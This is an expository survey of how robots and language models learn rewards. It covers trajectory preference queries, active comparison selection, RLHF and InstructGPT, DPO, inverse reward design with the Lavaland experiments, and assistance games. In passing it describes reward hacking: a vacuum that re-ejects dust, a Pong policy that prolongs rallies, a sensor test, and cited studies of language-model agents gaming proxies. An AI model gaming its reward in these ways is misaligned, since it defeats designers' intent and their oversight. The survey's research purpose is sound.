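In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked an expert to compare short clips instead of whole behaviours. The two clips begin in the same state and are usually ten steps long, and the expert picks the one closer to the behaviour they have in mind. From these choices, the system infers a probability distribution over the policy the expert wants, not over a reward. Fern and Tadepalli had also worked on the hidden-goal model of assistance.

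Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to choose the clips. In the first, the learner draws two policies from its belief and looks for a starting state from which they behave very differently. In the second, it generates many possible questions and asks the one whose answer should change its belief most. On four simulated tasks, choosing questions in these ways could be substantially more efficient than asking at random. But a program again gave the answers, following the same model of the expert that the learner assumed.

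In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) considered comparisons between two options wasteful because each choice conveys at most one bit of information. They cited a review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies along one dimension. They therefore had an expert rate a robot's grasps with numbers.

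Since people rate inconsistently, Daniel and colleagues modelled the ratings with a Gaussian process, which gives both an expected rating for each outcome and a measure of uncertainty about it. The robot learned to grasp by trial and error, with the expected rating as its reward. It asked the expert to rate a promising outcome only when its uncertainty was large compared with the usual noise in the ratings. The reward it learned for grasping a box also helped it learn to grasp a pestle. In a journal version, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) added a new way to choose questions and tested it on a real robot swinging up a pendulum.

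### Choosing which drives to compare

Most later work on comparisons uses the noisily rational model with two options. At β = 1, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])),

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to learn how a person wants a car to drive. People may find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical reward, but they can watch two simulated drives and pick the one they prefer. The system keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the reward function and updates it with Bayes' rule after each choice.

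Suppose a passenger's reward for a drive is w times the gap to the car in front, measured in tens of metres, minus the journey time in seconds. The system starts by giving w = 0, 1, 2 and 3 equal probability. Drive A's gap is 20 metres longer than drive B's, but drive A takes 3 seconds more, so R(A) − R(B) = 2w − 3. If the passenger picks A, the system updates these probabilities as follows.

| w | R(A) − R(B) | Probability of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
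|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | 25% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 25% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 25% | 47.6% |

To get the last column, the system multiplies each old belief by the probability of the answer, then divides by the sum of these products, which is 0.5. Before the division, the answer has therefore removed half of the total belief. Sadigh and colleagues called this quantity the volume removed. Their system looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less informative answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule as

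maximise min(1 − average P(A preferred), 1 − average P(B preferred)),

where the averages are over the current belief. In the example, both answers remove 0.5. Suppose the system could instead ask about a drive with a gap only 10 metres longer that takes 4 seconds more. It would expect the passenger to reject that drive 89% of the time, and this answer would remove only 0.11, so the first question is better.

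The system can construct its own traffic situations instead of choosing from a fixed set of clips. It can search over the car's controls, its starting position and the movements of other cars to find a situation in which the passenger's choice would be revealing. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. They also tested it with real people.

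Constructing each question takes time, and the person has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generated questions in batches, choosing ones that differed from each other. This shortened the total time but required more answers.

The rule also has a flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified in *Asking Easy Questions*. They proved that it gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Whatever the value of w, the passenger picks each of two identical drives half the time, so either answer removes the same share, 0.5, from every value of w, and the system learns nothing. They argued that the method had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other question that scored higher than its close neighbours.

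They recommended choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if w were known.

The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person can answer confidently. The table below compares the two rules in the driving example, starting from the original belief.

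| How drive A differs from drive B | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 20 m longer gap, 3 s slower | 0.50 | 0.44 bits |
| 40 m longer gap, 6 s slower | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |

All three questions remove the same volume, but the last has the highest information gain because the passenger can see a clear difference. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that robots learned faster when they chose questions by information gain. People who were asked about a real robot's movements also found these questions easier to answer. Wilson and colleagues had noticed in 2012 that clips are easier to judge when the policies behind them differ clearly.

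Even a well-chosen comparison gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations. Demonstrations carry more information, but they are often of poor quality when people have to operate a robot.

### Comparisons with deep neural networks

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up comparisons to tasks for which nobody had designed a list of features. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used one neural network for the policy and others to predict the reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

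1. The policy acted in the task, and reinforcement learning trained it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system selected pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picked the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not compare them.
3. The reward networks learned to predict the person's choices.

The networks used the logistic formula, with R(A) as the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. Training minimised the loss −log P(the chosen clip), which is 0.31 if a network gives the chosen clip a probability of 73% and 1.31 if it gives 27%.

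Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when one clip is much better. When the clips' rewards differ by 6, this assumption lowers the predicted probability that a rater chooses the better clip from 99.8% to 94.8%.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" usually trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions, rather than maintaining a full probability distribution over rewards. The system asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough estimate of how informative an answer would be, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

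The method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 comparisons per task. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as perfect simulated ones, depending on the task, and on one task they were better. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The method failed to get past the first level of Qbert. But in the driving game Enduro it beat a comparable algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

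The researchers also trained behaviours for which they had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. This is good evidence that people can teach a task they could not demonstrate, though the researchers supplied these comparisons themselves.

Feedback had to continue during training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, the reward networks captured just part of the true reward, and the policy learned unwanted behavior by maximizing that partial reward. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

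Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because they found that people's comparisons were more consistent. They also tested whether to train the reward networks on comparisons or numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Because the scores came from the true reward rather than from people, the test did not settle whether Daniel and colleagues were right about how much information human ratings convey.

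### The disputed ancestry of RLHF

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues. They compared their selection of uncertain clips with Daniel and colleagues' 2014 work. TAMER was less closely related. It had also learned from real people, but in much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

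Robotics therefore contributed the problem of teaching robots behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, as in Akrour's work with swarms and Daniel's with a grasping robot. Machine learning and statistics contributed the logistic formula, Wilson's short clips, and the deep reinforcement learning that made harder tasks possible. Only part of the robotics work came from the field of human-robot interaction, since Akrour and Daniel were mainly trying to get robots to learn.

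Christiano and colleagues also had the safety aim of communicating human goals to powerful systems. They cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei had helped to write. This aim helps explain why they cared about reducing the cost of human oversight. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

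In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) gave a different account of where RLHF came from, saying that Sadigh's work in 2015 and 2016 on learning rewards from comparisons "later, became known as RLHF". This is fair as a description of the idea, because Sadigh's system and RLHF both learn a reward from a person's choices between two behaviours, using nearly the same formula.

The citations give little support to the claim that Sadigh and colleagues influenced Christiano and colleagues. Sadigh and colleagues published their paper in July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues released theirs, which does not cite it. The two groups seem to have worked in parallel from older ideas. Dragan has a clearer link to the Christiano paper because it cites *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which she co-authored.

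The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first papers with an approach similar to RLHF, and Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper as the primary reference. It also mentions COACH, an algorithm from around the same time as the 2017 paper. COACH uses praise and blame to adjust its estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The textbook gives human teaching of agents more prominence than Christiano and colleagues did, since they drew mainly on preference research.

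### Comparisons for language models and robots

OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, shows what changed when developers applied the method to language models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model with the logistic formula. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on

R(answer) − k × log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)],

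where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and k is a positive number. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, where the reward model may be unreliable. Dragan and Srinivasa's bound on legible motion had a similar purpose.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the formula and the separate reward model, but used a single estimate of the reward instead of a probability distribution over possible rewards or even a group of three networks. The contractors mostly compared answers that the models had produced to a broad collection of prompts, rather than pairs that an algorithm had selected to be informative. OpenAI could pay for many thousands of rankings and wanted one model for all its users, whereas Sadigh's system had to learn one passenger's taste from as few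 answers as possible. A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain the reward is, and it averages over people who disagree. It also inherits any errors in the noisily rational model.

Some later methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the fact that the best policy under the penalty above reveals the reward that it maximises. For two answers to the same prompt,

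R(A) − R(B) = k × (log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]).

Putting this difference into the logistic formula lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Developers have also replaced many of the human judges. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model to judge which answers were less harmful, based on written principles. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming largely from automatic checks of its answers. For qualities that are harder to check, such as helpfulness, its developers used reward models based on preferences.

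Robotics researchers have kept working on how to ask fewer, better questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) discusses evidence that reducing uncertainty about the reward weights can be the wrong goal. In the driving example, if the car would drive the same way at w = 2 and w = 3, a question that distinguishes between them wastes the passenger's time.

Language models can also help choose the options people compare. In a 2025 paper, Jaden Clark, Donald Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh combine written instructions with comparisons to teach a four-legged robot expressive movements. A language model turns an instruction into several candidate movements, and the person's preferences among them refine the result, in as few as four questions. A robot may not need comparisons for tasks with a clear result. For example, the success records used to train π∗0.6 are more like Daniel's ratings than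 Sadigh's pairs of drives.

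## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

Pushes, ratings and comparisons give a robot evidence about an unwritten reward. Often, though, engineers write the reward themselves, and the robot maximises it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants, much as Javdani and colleagues' robot had treated joystick input.

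"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she trains a system to recognise both and writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. This works everywhere she tests it. Later the robot comes to lava. Its recognition system was not trained on lava, so the reward it computes there is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

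Alice's written reward is a proxy reward. Her true reward, the one she intended, would penalise lava. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called this kind of failure, where the designer leaves out something important, a negative side effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a machine collects reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as a robot vacuum that ejects dust to collect it again.

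### The reward design problem and its inverse

A designer who writes a proxy is solving a reward design problem, which has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows but cannot easily write down
- a training environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward function
- the set of proxies that the designer could write
- a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy.

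The designer tries to choose the proxy under which the robot's behaviour in training earns the most true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot knows the chosen proxy and everything on the list except the true reward, which it has to infer.

The idea of a reward design problem came from Satinder Singh and his co-authors, who had studied why a good proxy might differ from the goal it serves. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal that gained fitness whenever it was not hungry, but could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. A learner with limited abilities can therefore do better with a reward that differs from its real goal, whereas in inverse reward design the proxy differs because the designer has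 limited abilities and makes mistakes.

On the research podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a household robot company that fills a warehouse with mock homes, where its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. When the robot enters a real home, it should take into account that the engineers tested the reward only in the warehouse. Hadfield-Menell described this as an assistance game with two turns, in which the person writes a proxy reward and the robot then acts in a new environment.

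### How a proxy becomes evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in training. This is the noisily rational model with reward functions as the options:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β w · φ).

Here w lists the true weights, φ lists the feature totals the robot collects on average in training when it follows the proxy, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy.

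Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. The short route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the long route takes five steps on dirt. Each step reduces the reward by 1. Alice can write a proxy with no penalty for grass or one with an extra penalty of 2 for each step on grass, and the robot always takes the route with the highest reward under its proxy. She writes the penalty, so the robot takes the long route.

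If Alice's true penalty for grass is 2, the short route is worth −8 to her and the long route −5. At β = 1, the probability that she writes the penalty is exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + exp(−8)], or 95%. If she does not mind grass, the short route is worth −4, and the probability that she writes the penalty by mistake is 27%. A robot that starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely should therefore raise its probability that she minds to 78%.

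All of this information comes from the divisor. The long route is worth −5 whether or not Alice minds grass, so we can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the proxy she wrote with the one she did not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to how people interpret language. A listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

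The divisor also makes the calculation hard. It has two terms in the example, but if the weights can take any value, it becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies. The robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ for each proxy.

The researchers tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the proxies in the divisor with paths, which gives

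P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β w · φ) / [sum of exp(w · f(path)) over all paths]^β.

This is the maximum entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. At β = 3, the robot in the example updates as if Alice had shown it the long route three times, and its belief that she minds about grass rises to 98%, compared with 95% under the exact formula.

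### Why uncertainty is not enough

Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. It learns something about grass from Alice's proxy, but no training route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the value of any training route or the probability that Alice would write that proxy. Bayes' rule therefore leaves each lava weight with a probability of one third.

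This would be true even if Alice had thought of lava and written a penalty for it. The proxy affects the robot's belief only through the behaviour it produces in training, so the robot ignores any weight that did not affect that behaviour. This protects the robot from arbitrary weights, but it also discards what a careful designer knew and did not test.

The robot now has to choose between a direct four-step route, with one step on lava, and a six-step dirt route around the lava.

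| Lava weight | Direct route | Route round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | 6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

A planner that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it optimised a proxy with no lava penalty. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that planning under a fixed belief is equivalent to planning for the average reward function, so the robot's uncertainty does not affect its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. Their robot samples several reward functions from its belief and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward, which in this example goes round the lava.

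The averaging planner fails in this example because, under its belief, a good surprise is at least as likely as a bad one. If the possible lava weights were −20, 0 and +10, the direct route would average −7.3, and the averaging planner would also go around the lava. Worst-case planning substitutes for a prior under which unfamiliar things are more often harmful than useful.

It also depends on where the designer sets the zero on each feature's scale. Suppose the software counts lava relative to the direct route, so that the direct route has a lava count of 0 and the route round has −1. For each lava weight, the difference in reward between the two routes is the same as before. But the direct route now scores −4 whatever the lava weight, while the route round scores 4, −6 or −16. The cautious planner compares the worst score for each route, −4 and −16, and so drives through the lava.

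To avoid this, the planner needs a reference point, some behaviour that it scores the same under every reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state, and to behave as it did in training if the reference is the average features from training. The third option compares each path with all the other available paths. The training features worked best, probably because the new maps usually had a path like those in training.

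The robot was also more reliable when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. For a whole path, the sample must contain a single reward function that assigns low reward to every doubtful kind of terrain, and a small sample may not contain one.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

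In the simpler tests, the robot had features that covered every kind of terrain. One test reproduced Alice's problem. Another modelled reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. But relying on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot relied on neither alone and went to a target that both sensors recognised.

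The harder tests gave the robot no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers, which varied around averages that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as target, dirt or grass, and the reward depended on the label.

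Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, both in the simpler tests and with the raw numbers. The paper plots the fractions but does not state them. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which could label lava as the target before the robot computed any reward.

The robot could avoid a danger for which it had no feature, which is encouraging. But the maps were simple, the researchers had chosen their planning method by comparing several on the same kinds of task, and no real designer wrote the proxies. The model also treats designers' errors as random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

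The method has other limits. The robot needs an accurate model of the training environment, and it has to solve many planning problems. It considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of features, so if the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, probably none of these functions would come close to the true reward. A cautious robot avoids whatever it does not recognise, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask their designers questions.

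### Several proxies from one designer

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested the inference with people. Engineers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, but a change that fixes behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate proxy reward for each environment, then combined the proxies with Bayes' rule, as Javdani and colleagues' robot had combined successive joystick inputs.

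Thirty people used sliders to set reward weights for a grid world, and 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward, and the resulting robots' regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. Participants also found writing separate proxies easier.

Some of this improvement could have come from treating the proxies as evidence rather than from writing them separately. Ratner and colleagues tested this by applying the same inference to the single reward. This reduced the single reward's regret in the grid world, but separate proxies still did significantly better. Their advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the kinds of terrain, since people then had to balance all of them in each proxy.

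The participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. The robots also planned for the average reward, so the studies support the inference but not cautious planning.

### Questions for the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues' *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she has forgotten to penalise them, and it buys one the next time it shops.

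Inverse reward design would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, because Alice's proxy shows only which flight she considers best. Mindermann and colleagues therefore proposed a method in which the assistant would offer her a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. Suppose it offers two that ignore stops, and one might lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but if she picks the second reward function, the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

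Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than a single choice of the best. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of ten reward functions, there are ten possible outcomes, whereas comparing the functions in pairs can reveal which of 3,628,800 possible rankings the designer holds.

Mindermann and colleagues chose questions by information gain, the measure that Bıyık and colleagues later recommended for comparing drives. They tested the method on simulated flight shopping and a navigation task, with a program answering for Alice. Even when the questions offered small, random sets of reward functions, the assistant needed as few as five to do better in new environments than with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further.

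In one test, a wrong assumption also produced false confidence. The true reward included interactions between features, but the system considered only weighted sums of features. Its uncertainty fell as it received answers, yet it performed badly in new environments.

These questions still cannot reveal anything about lava if the training environment has none, because every reward function the designer can choose from would lead to behaviour that never touches it. The designer has to see an environment that contains lava.

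In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot choose that environment. Designers normally revise a reward when they happen to find a case where it fails. In this method, the robot treats each revision as evidence about the true reward, then proposes the situation where it expects the designer's next proxy to be most informative. In a simulated task where a car had to merge into the left lane, this reduced regret faster than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded ones. An almost empty road could be more useful than a busy one. One proposed case had only two other vehicles, and the current reward made the car crash.

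He and Dragan also tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The rewards the experts wrote with its help led to the fewest violations of seven checks, including checks for collisions, leaving the road and unnecessary stops. Some situations the method proposed exposed faults that the checks missed, such as a car narrowly avoiding a collision. But the robot can propose only situations that its simulator can produce, so if the real world contains something the simulator does not, the designer may still discover the failure after release.

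*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed this by having the robot keep asking questions after release. The robot groups the environments it meets into batches, asks the designer about each batch, and plans cautiously until it has the answers. In simulations where each batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible performance. The answers again came from a program, and a real designer would have to answer each question separately for every environment in a batch.

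Liampas also compared worst-case planning with a planner that maximises

average reward − c × variance of the reward,

where c sets how much the robot dislikes uncertainty. The variance penalty worked better in these tests, with c = 1. But it penalises good surprises even more than worst-case planning does. Suppose the direct route crosses a square of gold instead of lava, and the possible weights for gold are 0, 10 and 20. The direct route then scores −4, 6 or 16, which is always better than going round for −6. A worst-case planner takes it. At c = 1, the variance penalty is 66.7, so the other planner goes round. In Liampas's simulations, cautious robots sometimes stayed near their starting point and ignored the goal, a problem known as "blindness to success".

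### Proxies in language models

A reward model trained on human comparisons is also a proxy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it as a substitute for a ground-truth reward that developers find hard to specify. The answers that people compared correspond to Alice's training environment. An answer unlike any of these is like lava, because reward models that fit the comparisons equally well may score it very differently. InstructGPT's drift penalty is similar to the cautious robot's fallback on its training behaviour, but the penalty does not depend on how uncertain the reward is.

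Using inverse reward design directly on a language model would take a lot of computation, because the exact calculation requires the model's behaviour under many alternative proxies, and each proxy could require another training run. Recent papers seem to have taken up the problem more than they have used the method. *RHyVE* (2026) treats reward functions written by language models as hypotheses to verify before use. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the 2017 paper and returns to simple grid worlds to study agents built on language models.

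*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from an agent that does not know the true reward and optimises a proxy for it. It assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment. This is reasonable for the lava, which Alice had never seen when she wrote her proxy. But her proxy did depend on the grass and dirt where she tested it, and inverse reward design uses that dependence to work out which of her weights to trust.

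## Assistance games

In inverse reward design, a person writes a reward function and the robot then works alone. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot can also demonstrate a task, correct a mistake or answer a question while the robot works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had already defined a model that covers all of these cases. In this model, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Later papers often call the model an assistance game.

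Assistance games were a response to a simpler plan. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a former researcher in the area, people considered using inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise that reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to using inverse reinforcement learning in this way. The first is that if a robot inferred from a person's behaviour that they want coffee, and adopted their reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

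The second objection is harder to answer. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task efficiently, as if no robot were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where to find the spare coffee. A good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup, even if the result was undrinkable. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for any of this, because the robot only watches the person act.

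### The game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions for the person and a set of actions for the robot
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) from state s to state s′, which depends on both the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the true parameter θ (theta)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

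The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Because the players share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so neither behavior needs a separate reward.

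Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the assistance game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to get an employee to pursue the employer's interests. Unlike an employee, the robot in the game has no desires of its own, so it can come into conflict with the human only because it doesn't fully know what the human wants. The model therefore doesn't address how to build a robot that really has the objective of serving the human's interests.

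### Why the robot needs only its belief

Games in which teammates hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must consider everything the others may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. The person looks up their own θ and does what the rule says. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is

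|S| × |Θ|.

A kitchen with 100 states and four possible recipes gives 400. The coordinator learns about θ from what the person does:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × [1 if δ(θ) is the action the person took, otherwise 0].

If the rule was "chop tomatoes for soup, otherwise slice bread" and the person slices bread, the coordinator can rule out soup.

In a POMDP, the best action depends only on the current belief. Every assistance game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

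However, the coordinator is imaginary, and the theorem describes what the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy, and they left open how two independent players would coordinate.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why an efficient demonstration can be the wrong one. A person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what the person made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

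Suppose the person ignores the robot and maximises the value of their own two items. They make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

At θ = 0.49, the person only slightly prefers staples to paperclips, so 90 staples are worth less to them than 50 staples and 50 paperclips.

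| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

In general, making staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51. The person should switch where these are equal:

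92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry, the person should switch to paperclips at 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, they should make one of each. The robot's best response stays the same, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

If the robot knew θ, it would switch from making 90 staples to making 50 of each at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444. The robot can therefore learn almost exactly what it needs to know from the person's three possible actions. But the average benefit is small, because the two policies differ only when θ is close to 0.5. Over all values of θ, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but gives little indication of how much this matters in practice.

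### Demonstrations that teach

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a shortcut that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. A program first calculates φ_θ, the average feature totals that the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. It then chooses the demonstration path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second penalises a path whose feature totals φ(τ) would mislead the robot, and η (eta) sets the importance of teaching.

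The experiment compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones on a simulated grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started somewhere random and acted alone, using a reward it had inferred with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both valuable areas.

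The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, with 3 features and with 10. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards in both cases (p < 0.0001). But no people took part, and the program that chose the demonstrations knew exactly how the robot would learn from them. The result shows how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but not whether people would teach this way.

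A further test varied β, the parameter in the noisily rational model for how rational the robot assumes the person to be. Teaching worked best at an intermediate value, because a robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes perfect behaviour, the person cannot show which of the many rewards with the same best path is theirs.

### What came from robotics

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their instructive demonstrations to Dragan and Srinivasa's legible motion. In both, a program chooses movements that help an observer make the right inference, but in the demonstrations the observer is the robot.

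They also described the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues as a special case in which θ is a particular goal. The methods of Abbeel and Ng, Ratliff and colleagues, and Ziebart and colleagues became ways for the robot to update its belief about θ when the person demonstrates without taking the robot into account. The paper does not cite Javdani and colleagues' work on joystick control, although later researchers counted it as an early, small assistance game.

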